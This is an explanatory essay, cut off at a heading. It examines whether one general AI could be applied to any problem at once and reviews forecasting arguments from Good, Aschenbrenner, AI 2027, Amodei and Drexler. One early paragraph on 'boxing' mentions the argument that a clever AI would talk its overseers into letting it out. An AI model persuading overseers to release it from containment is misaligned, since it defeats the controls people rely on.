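# The "God in a box" assumption: could a general-purpose AI be put to work on any problem at once?

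## What the assumption says and why it matters to forecasts

The God-in-a-box assumption is that researchers will build one fully general artificial intelligence (AI), and that people will be able to apply it to any problem as soon as it exists. Many forecasters assume some version of this when they estimate when AI will transform science or the economy. Some people who build AI assume it too. For example, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wants general AI as a "meta-tool" for understanding the universe, according to *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (Gray, 2026).

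"God in a box" is an informal label with no clear originator. In forecasting, it refers to an AI that arrives complete and ready to use. The phrase means something different in AI safety. Envisioning's *God in a Box*, an entry in a consultancy's glossary, applies it to a superintelligent AI that its makers lock away from the outside world. The usual name for that strategy is "boxing". The makers cut the system off from the internet, let it communicate only through narrow channels, and have people review each answer before anyone acts on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a clever enough system would talk its overseers into letting it out. Someone could think boxing hopeless and still accept the God-in-a-box assumption, or the reverse.

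The similar phrase "brain in a box in a basement" describes how the AI comes to exist. *Foom & Doom 1* uses it for a scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. The God-in-a-box assumption is about what happens after that. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, described something closer to this assumption in January 2026 when he spoke of "God AI", a single model that would understand human language, genomes, proteins and physics all supremely well. He put its arrival on "biblical scales" and doubted that any company believes it is close, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques well respected people*.

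### Four claims in one

Suppose a company announces a new AI, and on the first morning a hospital wants to use it to run billing, a drug company to design a drug, and a power company to repair a failing grid. All three can get what they want that week only if four separate claims are true.

Breadth is the claim that one system is competent at nearly all kinds of task. Here the same AI has to be good at insurance paperwork, chemistry and electrical engineering. Its developers could in principle achieve this by brute force, training it on millions of old insurance claims, every known drug and a long record of grid failures. Such a system would be broad, but its skills might not extend beyond what its training data covered.

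Transfer is the claim that the system's competence carries over to problems that were not in its training. For example, the hospital's insurer may have just introduced a new payment scheme, the drug may have to act on a protein nobody has studied, and the grid may be failing in a way no engineer has recorded. A system with breadth but no transfer would have handled last year's versions of all three jobs but would fail at these.

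Readiness is the claim that the system needs little or no integration work, which is everything it takes to fit an AI to one use. An AI could be brilliant at unfamiliar problems and still lack a login to the hospital's records. Somebody has to grant access, write down billing rules that may be known only to two people in the accounts office, and decide which claims a person must check. The drug company has to connect the AI to its laboratory data and to the chemists who will make the molecule. The power company will want a long series of tests before it lets new software operate switches.

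Simultaneity is the claim that people can use the system everywhere at the same time. Even an AI that needs no set-up runs on chips, and there may not be enough chips to serve every hospital, laboratory and power company at once. If the supplier has to ration its service, one hospital might start using the AI immediately and a power company a year later.

Each claim can therefore hold without the next, and a later claim can hold without an earlier one. A spam filter, for example, needs almost no set-up and runs in millions of inboxes at once, but it has no breadth. So evidence for one claim may not support the others. A model that passes exams in fifty subjects has shown breadth and perhaps some transfer, but its marks don't help us estimate how long a hospital would take to install it.

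### What "general" means

A specialist system is an AI built or trained for one task or field. A general-purpose model is a single trained model used for many tasks. The familiar examples are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and power chatbots. Generality is a matter of degree, and in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) set out five levels of it, above a zero for a system that can do nothing in any domain. They also placed four real systems on the scale.

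| Level | What the system can do | Systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| G.1, single speciality | Master one task, with no carry-over even to close relatives of it | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2, task domain mastery | Master a family of related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3, multiple task domain mastery | Work across domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic | The chatbots ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
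| G.4, majority task domain mastery | Work across most domains of human cognitive tasks | None of the four |
| G.5, fully general | Do every human cognitive task in every domain | None of the four |

Both chatbots are now several generations old, so the empty rows reflect the choice of examples, not the limits of current AI. The scale measures almost nothing but breadth. Transfer is a factor only at G.1, and a G.5 system could still need a year of integration work in each hospital. "Fully general" here means as general as people. A stricter theoretical ideal is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that can learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate, but no computer can run it.

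The more common word for the top of such a scale is AGI, or artificial general intelligence. The plainest reading is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. *AGI*, a brief from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition, in which AGI would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. A 1997 definition from work on international security adds that such systems must be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes highly autonomous systems that outdo people at most economically valuable work. Definitions also depend on which people the AI is compared with. Morris and colleagues, whose 2024 taxonomy Kasirzadeh and Gabriel build on, rate performance separately from breadth. In their taxonomy,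 a "competent" general system equals the median skilled adult on most tasks, while a "superhuman" one beats everybody. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the same model is AGI only because one compares it with the median adult and the other with the best in the world.

On that reading, AGI guarantees breadth and not much else. The 1997 wording comes closest to including readiness, though "usable" leaves open how much work must be done before the system is used. Defining AGI as a system that can do any job from its first day would not show how much preparation a real system would need in a hospital. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans warns against a move of this kind. If people define AGI as equal to humans in every way, and then presume that more computing power would make it far more intelligent and that it could escape any controls, their conclusion that it is dangerous begs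 the question. Evans compares this to Anselm's medieval proof of God, which takes God's existence from the definition of God.

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) accepted that very powerful AI is real but doubted that AGI is a well-defined concept, because he sees a continuum with no discrete point. If he is right, there may be no particular day when AGI first exists, which is awkward for any forecast that counts from that day.

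A language model on its own only turns an input into an output. To run a hospital's billing, it has to work as an agent, an AI that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. This is a working definition, since there is no standard one, according to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026). Even the leading companies differ in emphasis, with OpenAI stressing the independent completion of tasks for a user and Anthropic stressing the model's control over its own steps and tools. A model becomes an agent largely through its harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. A model without a harness can draft a letter about a disputed bill, but the same model can find the error and refile the claim if a harness connects it to the billing system. More generally, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one underlying model can vary hugely as an agent, depending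 on its surroundings and the tools people add to it. So a question like "can this AI do billing?" often has no answer until someone specifies the harness.

Developers also train models by trial and error, which researchers call reinforcement learning. They put the model in a training environment, a simulated task with automatic scoring. The model makes many attempts, and the training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After learning from professional games, AlphaGo improved in this way by playing against itself. The method works best where scoring is quick and easy. A program can instantly check a hospital bill against the correct total, but it takes years to find out whether a new drug helps patients. A large part of the dispute over transfer is about how much practice on easily scored tasks improves a model at tasks that are hard to score.

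### The General Problem Solver and expert systems

AI researchers aimed at generality almost from the start. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program they hoped would solve many kinds of problem by one method. *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a page from the University of Texas at Austin, sets out the steps. The program starts with descriptions of the present state and the goal, and a set of moves, called operators, that change one state into another. It finds a difference between the present state and the goal, looks up in a table which operators tend to reduce that kind of difference, applies one, and compares again. A traveller going from London to Edinburgh could reason the same way. The difference is distance, and a train reduces distance, but trains leave from the station, so the next goal is to reach the station.

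The method appealed to people because nothing in it is specific to trains, chess or logic. But a person had to supply the states, the operators and the table for every new area, so GPS was hardly ready to start on a new problem, despite its broad method. It solved puzzles and proved theorems but never got as far as real-world problems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) counts GPS as a failure that nonetheless helped make general intelligence a goal of the field. It notes that people at the time mostly blamed the implementation rather than the goal. Newell kept the goal and, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), worked for decades on the inflexibilities that had stopped GPS and related programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

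Other researchers concluded that generality itself required a lot of computation. In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg explained how their work on a program called DENDRAL led them to this view. DENDRAL worked out the structure of a molecule from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. In its general form, one part of the program listed every chemically plausible structure for a given formula, and another used chemical theory to predict the reading each would produce. This worked for small molecules, but for larger ones the list grew far too long and each check took too much computer time.

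So DENDRAL's builders wrote rules for particular families of molecules, like those an experienced chemist uses to discard most candidates before starting. For the family called amines, they estimated that the specialised methods ran as much as 30,000 times faster than the program's most general ones. One amine with 20 carbon atoms had about 14.7 million possible structures. The rules reduced these to nearly 1.3 million using the mass spectrometer's data alone, and to exactly one with extra data from a second instrument. But by its builders' own account, DENDRAL performed like a novice or worse across most of chemistry.

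Feigenbaum and Newell had each suggested that the more kinds of problem a method accepts, the less power it has on any one of them. Some researchers went further and proposed the "big switch" hypothesis, in which a general problem solver is really a set of specialized solvers with a switch to select among them. DENDRAL ended up as a compromise, with a default switch position that selected general methods and a companion program that used general chemical theory to write rules for new chemical families automatically.

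DENDRAL was among the first expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of one field. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) describes the strategy as starting with detailed knowledge of a specific task and reaching generality later by automating the way programs acquire such knowledge. In practice, much of that knowledge came from slow, careful sessions with experts, and builders had to start again in each new field. *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (Newell, 1983) observes that AI proceeds largely by tackling one task after another, such as game-playing, theorem-proving and medical diagnosis.

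Today's general-purpose models learn from data much of what DENDRAL's builders had to write by hand, so a trade-off among hand-written methods is poor evidence about what such models cannot do. The GPS story is more useful as a warning about readiness, since a program that accepts any problem in principle may still leave most of the work to whoever describes the problem to it.

### Why forecasters care

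If all four claims hold, the date of invention is nearly the date of impact, so a forecaster has to predict only one date. If a laboratory finished its AI in March, for example, hospitals, drug companies and power companies would all be using it by April. If a claim fails, one date is no longer enough, for reasons that depend on the claim. Without breadth, there is no single invention to date. Without transfer, each field has to wait until someone has trained a system for it. Without readiness, each field has to wait for integration work. Without simultaneity, some fields have to wait while the AI is put to work on others.

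AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* predicts a delay between AGI and its economic effects. Even after AI crosses some agreed threshold of ability, the essay argues, industries will need many complementary innovations before they become more productive, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel agree that generality alone does not transform a society, since a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions. But they see mounting support for the view that a fully general AI would have many of these properties too. The two sources disagree about whether enough generality would lead to the other properties, for instance because the AI could do its own integration work.

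Not every forecaster needs all four claims at full strength. *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, includes a dispute over whether the transformation will come mainly from superhuman AI researchers, a "country of geniuses", or from the automation of everyday work across the economy. A forecaster who expects it to come mainly from AI researchers needs only much weaker versions of readiness and simultaneity, at least for the first discoveries, because equipping a few laboratories is far easier than equipping every hospital and power grid.

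## The case for one system that can be pointed at any problem

The hope that AI will change the world mainly by doing research is much older than today's models. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

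Good wrote breadth into the definition, but the explosion requires only skill at designing AI. A machine that was excellent at designing AI but bad at chemistry could still build a successor that was good at both. A company would therefore only have to build a machine that could build a God in a box. That makes the argument hard to rebut by pointing to the weaknesses of current systems. But Good's conclusion covers only invention. Even if people never needed to invent anything again, they might still spend decades testing and installing what the machines had invented.

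### Intelligence as a single quantity

Good's argument treats intelligence as something a machine can simply have more of, whatever the task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to make that idea exact. In words, their definition is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In mathematics, it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

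The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
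- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its results everywhere.

The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Collecting 80% of the possible reward adds about 0.0008 to an agent's score in the first environment and less than a millionth in the second. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

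The definition gives the God-in-a-box assumption a respectable theoretical basis. It covers breadth, because the sum runs over every computable environment, and a form of transfer, because the agent isn't told which environment it is in and has to learn as it goes. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score. But no program can calculate $K(\mu)$ for every environment, which makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They instead used a sample of randomly generated programs as environments and ran simple learning agents in them.

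The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights matters in practice because a program that simulated a hospital's billing office, with all its insurers and exceptions, might be millions of bits long and so have almost no weight. An agent could fail at billing and at every other job people would pay for, and still get very close to the top score.

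The formula doesn't include the work of preparing an agent for a problem. Each agent starts with a working connection to its environment, a fixed set of actions and a reward signal. A hospital would have to build all of that before its AI could start learning, much as people had to describe each new problem to the General Problem Solver.

### Solve intelligence first

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis has often described the company's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. If one general method will eventually handle proteins, fusion reactors and new materials, it may be wasteful to spend twenty years on a separate method for each. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" offers some support for the plan from the history of AI, in which general methods that exploit more computing power have tended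 to beat methods built on human expertise. But DeepMind didn't wait to solve intelligence before working on specific problems. AlphaFold, for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, is a specialist system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took the same approach to his company's finances. At an event in May 2019, he said that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no idea how it one day might. Once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn investors a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said he really believed this would happen. People at OpenAI found an answer themselves, selling developers access to their models from 2020 and subscriptions to ChatGPT from 2023. This shows that a company can make a lot of money from AI before building a generally intelligent system, but it doesn't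 refute Altman's plan, since nobody had a fully general system to ask.

Altman was still using the same picture seven years later. In July 2026 he told Morse (2026), in *Sam Altman*, an episode of the podcast Relentless, that OpenAI was close to creating "a genie that can grant any wish". NDTV Profit's *A Genie That Can Grant Any Wish* adds that he called the space of possible wishes incredibly big and stressed that people would still have to choose which problems to solve. He also said that humanity was now in the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes an analyst, Brian Jackson, who replied that AI was not yet setting its own goals. That may be a good objection to the claim about the singularity, but it doesn't apply to the genie, which only needs to carry out other people's goals.

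Some of Altman's own remarks suggest a bigger problem for the image, which is that a lot may need to happen between the wish and the result. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he gave two reasons why AI had taken so long to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. The models had kept improving, and people "just hadn't really used them to go look at everything out there". If the second reason is right, models could have found some of those flaws sooner. In another podcast interview, he resisted a prediction that every business would be up for grabs in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he counted himself among those whose timelines for AI had been too ambitious.

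### Generality as a threshold

In 2023, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), argued that generality is all or nothing. That would be a reason to expect one system that handles everything, rather than a long series of systems that each handle a bit more than the last.

It starts from an analogy with computers. A machine is Turing-complete if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A machine either has this property or lacks it. The property doesn't take much machinery to achieve, but a machine that falls just short of it is far more limited. Ruthenis thinks intelligence has a similar threshold, for these reasons:

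1. People can model anything that mathematics can describe. They do it by grouping parts into wholes that follow rules of their own, so that a run of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market. Memory limits them, but Ruthenis regards that as a difference of degree, which pen and paper can reduce.
2. Every mind is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to work with summaries. It can't know in advance what kind of summary the next problem will call for.
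3. It therefore needs a procedure that can take any new model, including one it has only just invented, and use it to plan.
4. A system with this procedure can in principle work on any problem. A system without it can only adapt methods it already has.

If Ruthenis is right, nobody can build an AI that is brilliant at mathematics but incapable of anything else. Inventing a new field of mathematics requires devising unfamiliar concepts and reasoning with them, and the same procedure would work for engineering or for deceiving people. The argument therefore directly supports the claim that ability in one field transfers to others, which implies that a single system could work on a broad range of problems.

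The threshold argument gives much less support to the claim that a general AI would be ready to work on any problem at once. Ruthenis accepts that a system might cross the threshold and still rely mostly on its old methods for a while, and notes that modern humans hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built civilisations. One reader who agreed about the threshold added that humans have crossed it and still need years of education to become aeronautical engineers. By the same reasoning, a general AI might need a long apprenticeship before a power company could let it repair a grid.

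Another reader challenged the analogy, pointing out that computers became Turing-complete decades ago and that researchers have since combined them with planning methods in many ways without a sudden leap. AIXI can plan with every model a computer could run, yet its practical approximations have not been correspondingly impressive. Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is only a precondition and that the hard part is the planning procedure. A person can hear the rules of a new game and work out some tactics before playing, whereas animals, according to Ruthenis, learn only from direct experience of rewards.

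This reply saves the argument but removes much of the support that the analogy provided. Mathematicians can prove that universal computation has a sharp threshold, but nobody has a comparable proof for planning, so the claim has to rest on observations of humans, animals and AI.

A jump can also happen without any all-or-nothing property. A third reader gave the example of the infinite sum $a + ar + ar^2 + \dots$, which equals $a/(1-r)$ when $r$ is between 0 and 1. Raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the total from $2a$ to $2.5a$. Raising $r$ from 0.8 to 0.9 takes the total from $5a$ to $10a$, and the total grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1. If $r$ stood for how reliably a system can build on its own earlier work, steady improvements would bring modest gains for years and then enormous ones. A forecaster who found this plausible could expect a sudden change and still think of generality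 as a matter of degree.

Language models have turned out to be an awkward test of the threshold. In 2023 Ruthenis argued that they had a vast stock of ready-made methods but no way to make new ones, and took their lack of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence of this. That evidence is now out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Perhaps the models crossed the threshold and the world did not change overnight, or perhaps a system can get much further by recombining known methods than Ruthenis thought. Ruthenis warned that a weak general system would be very hard to distinguish from one that wasn't general. If so, forecasters can't easily use the theory to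 tell whether the threshold has already been crossed.

### The drop-in remote worker

A hospital manager could accept everything so far and still ask how the AI would start working in the billing office. The best-known answer comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his long essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected AI companies to build a drop-in remote worker, an AI that joins a firm as a new remote employee would, with no special integration work.

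The argument begins with the gap between a model's intelligence and how much of it people can use. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a bright recruit who had started the job five minutes ago. It knew nothing about the firm, could think about a problem for only the equivalent of a few minutes, and could not use a computer properly. He called removing these limits "unhobbling" and expected three improvements. Models would take in a firm's documents and message history. They would learn to plan and correct themselves over projects lasting weeks or months. They would also use a computer as an office worker does, with email, video calls and ordinary software.

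Until that happens, the customer has to make up for the handicaps. A hospital with a weaker model must split its billing into small steps, write software that feeds the model the right records at each step, and reorganise the office so that somebody checks the results. This takes time and money, and much of the work is useful only for that model in that office. A capable enough agent would need far less help. The hospital would give it an account, introduce it to the staff and assign it some claims. If only two people in the accounts office knew the unwritten rules, the agent could ask them.

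Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies might remove the handicaps before most firms had finished fitting the weaker models into their work. Suppose a hospital would need three years to rebuild its billing around today's model, and a drop-in worker goes on sale after two. The hospital gets almost nothing from AI for two years, then most of the benefit within weeks. If thousands of firms are in the same position, AI use jumps across the economy even though the models improved steadily. Aschenbrenner likened this to a sonic boom. The jump could be even larger if managers see it coming, because they then have a good reason not to start the three-year project.

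This is probably the best argument for using the God-in-a-box assumption in forecasting, because it explains why a forecaster shouldn't simply extend the current trend. Aschenbrenner's account predicts slow adoption of weak models, so slow adoption of those models can't count as evidence that firms will be slow to adopt strong ones.

The argument depends most on readiness. It requires breadth only across jobs that people can do remotely, so a drop-in worker might run the billing and plan the grid repair, but it wouldn't do the physical work. It also requires enough transfer for an agent to learn how an unfamiliar firm works. For the whole economy to leap at once, simultaneity is also necessary, and Aschenbrenner expected companies to have enough chips to run many millions of copies.

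The argument could fail in two places. First, the leap in use depends on the handicaps disappearing more or less together. If AI companies remove them one at a time, each new agent will need a little less integration work than the last, and use will climb steadily. Second, the comparison with a recruit leaves out some of the integration work. A hospital already has rules about what a new clerk may see, who supervises the clerk and who is liable for a mistake. It has to write such rules for an AI. A very able agent could draft them, but the agent can't approve its own access to patients' records. Measurements of integration work at real firms can show how much of it an agent can't do for itself.

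### How *AI 2027* uses the idea

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turns similar expectations into a detailed story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The early part of the story describes many obstacles to deployment, which critics of the God-in-a-box assumption might not expect. In 2025, AI personal assistants can order a burrito but struggle to find regular users, while coding agents take instructions over workplace chat, much as employees do. By early 2026, OpenBrain is selling Agent-1, which knows more facts than any human but can't finish a simple video game it hasn't played before. *AI 2027* compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. Late that year, the US Department of Defense starts to buy more from OpenBrain, but the department's bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration.

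In *AI 2027*, progress speeds up because OpenBrain concentrates on AI that accelerates AI research. The scenario follows Good's argument and adds dates. Agent-1 at first raises the speed of progress in algorithms to 1.5 times what people would manage alone. Improved versions raise it to twice the human rate, and Agent-2 raises it to three times that rate in January 2027. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The authors called this roughly their median guess and thought that it could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

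In AI 2027, the remote worker arrives in July 2027, when OpenBrain releases a cheap model that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers. Yet there has also never been a better time to be a consultant who helps businesses integrate AI, so even in this scenario they need help putting it to work. Once the AIs are superintelligent, governments set up special economic zones where robot factories can be built without the usual red tape. The scenario includes most of the obstacles that sceptics raise, but very capable AI, and governments eager to use it, clear them within months.

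The research speed-up is therefore the most important part of the forecast, and the authors were less sure of its timing than many readers assumed. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. One of them told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that many people at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind expect something like the scenario, although opinion inside the companies varies widely. These people's views deserve some weight because they see unreleased models, but the scenario depends on hospitals as well as AI research, and they know much less about hospitals.

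### A country of geniuses, with limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects equally broad AI but describes more carefully what might limit it. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its makers can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Amodei calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would have breadth, transfer and a good deal of simultaneity.

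Amodei then asks how much the geniuses could actually get done. Economists often ask how much extra output one more unit of something brings when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence, and lists five things that can run short when intelligence doesn't:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished.
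- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but they can't choose among them without results from larger accelerators.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits all take time.
- **Physical laws.** For example, no signal can travel faster than light.

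The geniuses might design a promising molecule for the drug company in an afternoon, but chemists would still have to make it, and patients would have to take it long enough to show whether it works.

Amodei thinks that, given time, the geniuses could find ways around most of these limits, for instance by designing experiments that answer several questions at once or trials that need fewer patients. He regards only the laws of physics as absolute. More intelligence could also remove almost entirely some delays that have nothing to do with laboratories. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Taking the limits into account, Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

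A tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary, but it would fall far short of solving any problem at once. Amodei and Altman seem to agree on roughly how capable the AI will be. They differ over how often a lack of intelligence is what holds up progress, and that varies from one problem to the next. Almost all of a hospital's billing happens on computers, so once the hospital has given its permission, little else would slow the AI down. A drug has to be tested in living bodies, so the same AI could be equally brilliant at both tasks and still finish the billing years earlier.

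## The case for many task-focused services instead of one general system

Good, Altman and Amodei all picture general ability as belonging to one kind of system, even if its makers run millions of copies. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, thought that people could get the same range of abilities from AI without building such a system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls this alternative "comprehensive AI services". One AI might translate, another design aircraft and a third prove theorems. Each could be far better than any human at its own job while being unable to do the others.

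Drexler defines a service as any task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. He starts from services because people value AI for what it does for them. A hospital, for example, uses billing software to get paid by insurers, and gains nothing if the software can also design spacecraft.

### General ability without a general system

Drexler argues that a collection of AI services can be as general as AGI, even though no single service is, if some of them can build whatever services are missing. With a fixed set, somebody would sooner or later need a job done that no service covers, whereas a general intelligence ought to be able to learn it. But developing a new service is itself a service, so the collection can include it. The collection would then have the breadth that the God-in-a-box assumption attributes to a single system.

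No single machine has to be able both to learn everything and to do everything, because learning can be separated from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. The two abilities usually go together in humans, but an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve problems. AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version of it. With self-driving cars, a central process can learn from the millions of miles that a whole fleet drives each day, and every car then downloads the result.

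Drexler applied the same reasoning to Good's intelligence explosion. If advances in AI can gradually automate any human task, they can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these requires a system that can do everything. Each improvement speeds up the next round of research, so progress could accelerate across a whole industry without any machine redesigning itself. This argument removes one of the main reasons for expecting a God in a box, the belief that only such a machine could start the explosion. But it doesn't show that a collection of research tools would work as well as one very able researcher, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

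Drexler also thought that specialists have a lasting advantage. A chemical company would gain little by merging the daily work of its chemists and accountants, because neither group needs to know much of what the other knows. An AI can also divide work among specialists internally. Drexler's example was a translation system containing thousands of small networks, with a manager component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the networks came to specialise in different features of language, although nobody had assigned them any. This is good evidence that dividing labour helps, but it is little evidence about whether companies would build separate systems, because the developers trained the specialists together as parts of one system.

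Drexler still expected somebody to build a general agent unless others actively prevented it, partly because so many people want to and partly because good AI services would make it easier. He claimed only that people don't need one and would be safer with services. A translation service, for example, might know a great deal about history and chemistry but use that knowledge only to translate.

### A service that builds a service

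Suppose the hospital's insurer stops paying for each procedure and starts paying according to how well patients recover. The hospital's billing service has never handled such a scheme. Drexler suggests thinking of every task and every service as a point in a "task space", where similar ones lie close together. A computer can represent each point as a list of numbers and measure closeness by cosine similarity:

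$$\text{similarity}(t, s) = \frac{t \cdot s}{\lVert t \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}$$

Here $t$ is the list for the task and $s$ is the list for a service. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. If no entries are negative, a score of 1 means the lists have the same proportions and 0 means they have nothing in common.

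Real systems learn lists with tens to thousands of entries, but this illustration uses four: insurance claims, medical codes, payment by results and board games. The new task is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the old billing service is (1, 1, 0, 0), so their similarity is $2/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.82. A program that plays Go is (0, 0, 0, 1) and has a similarity of 0 to the new task. The billing service is the better place to start, but it doesn't cover payment by results.

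The collection could fill the gap in these steps:

1. One service turns the hospital's request into a specification and checks unclear points with the accounts office, such as what counts as a recovery.
2. A matching service finds the old billing service, and a training service tries to adapt it using examples of the new claims.
3. If that fails, a broader and slower research service tries other designs, training methods and data.
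4. Separate services test the result, including one that searches for claims the new service gets wrong.
5. The hospital starts using a fixed version, while other services collect its errors and prepare upgrades.

Developing a new service for the first hospital that needs it takes time, data and computing power, but later hospitals can use it almost immediately. The collection of services therefore doesn't need transfer, since no single system has to apply its competence to an unfamiliar problem, but the first user of each new service has to wait. If that wait is a month, a forecaster has to consider each new task separately, but if it is a minute, the hospital's manager could hardly tell the collection from a God in a box, especially as Drexler expected mature services to share one seamless interface.

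### Lumpy progress

How long people wait for AI to improve in their field depends partly on how much each advance helps with other tasks. The economist Robin Hanson discusses this as "lumpiness", which Bergal (2019) describes as how far progress comes from a few big improvements instead of many small ones made steadily. If progress is lumpy, one advance might improve billing, chemistry and grid repair together, but otherwise people in each field mostly wait for improvements specific to it.

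Suppose an economy has $10 billion to spend on automating 1,000 tasks. If each task needs its own $10 million system, companies will have automated 500 tasks by the time they have spent half the money. Now suppose they must first spend $9 billion on one general model, which they can then adapt to each task for $1 million. The total cost is the same, but companies automate no tasks until they have spent the first $9 billion, then automate all 1,000 with the remaining $1 billion. A forecaster who looked only at the number of automated tasks would have almost no warning of the jump.

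Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, separates this from the question of how many tasks one system should handle, which he compares with the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a monopolist in each industry and then a few giants that ran everything. Most scholars now doubt that this would happen even without regulation. A firm tends to do work itself when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. By the same logic, the hospital might want one AI for billing and patient records but buy translation from another provider.

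The comparison is useful, but it may underrate how easily an AI can expand into new fields. A firm that enters a new field has to hire people and managers, who must coordinate with everyone else. A developer can often add a field to a general model by adding training data. Hanson also told Bergal in 2019 that human-level AI was a century away, perhaps several, which now looks far too long.

### Whether people would prefer agents

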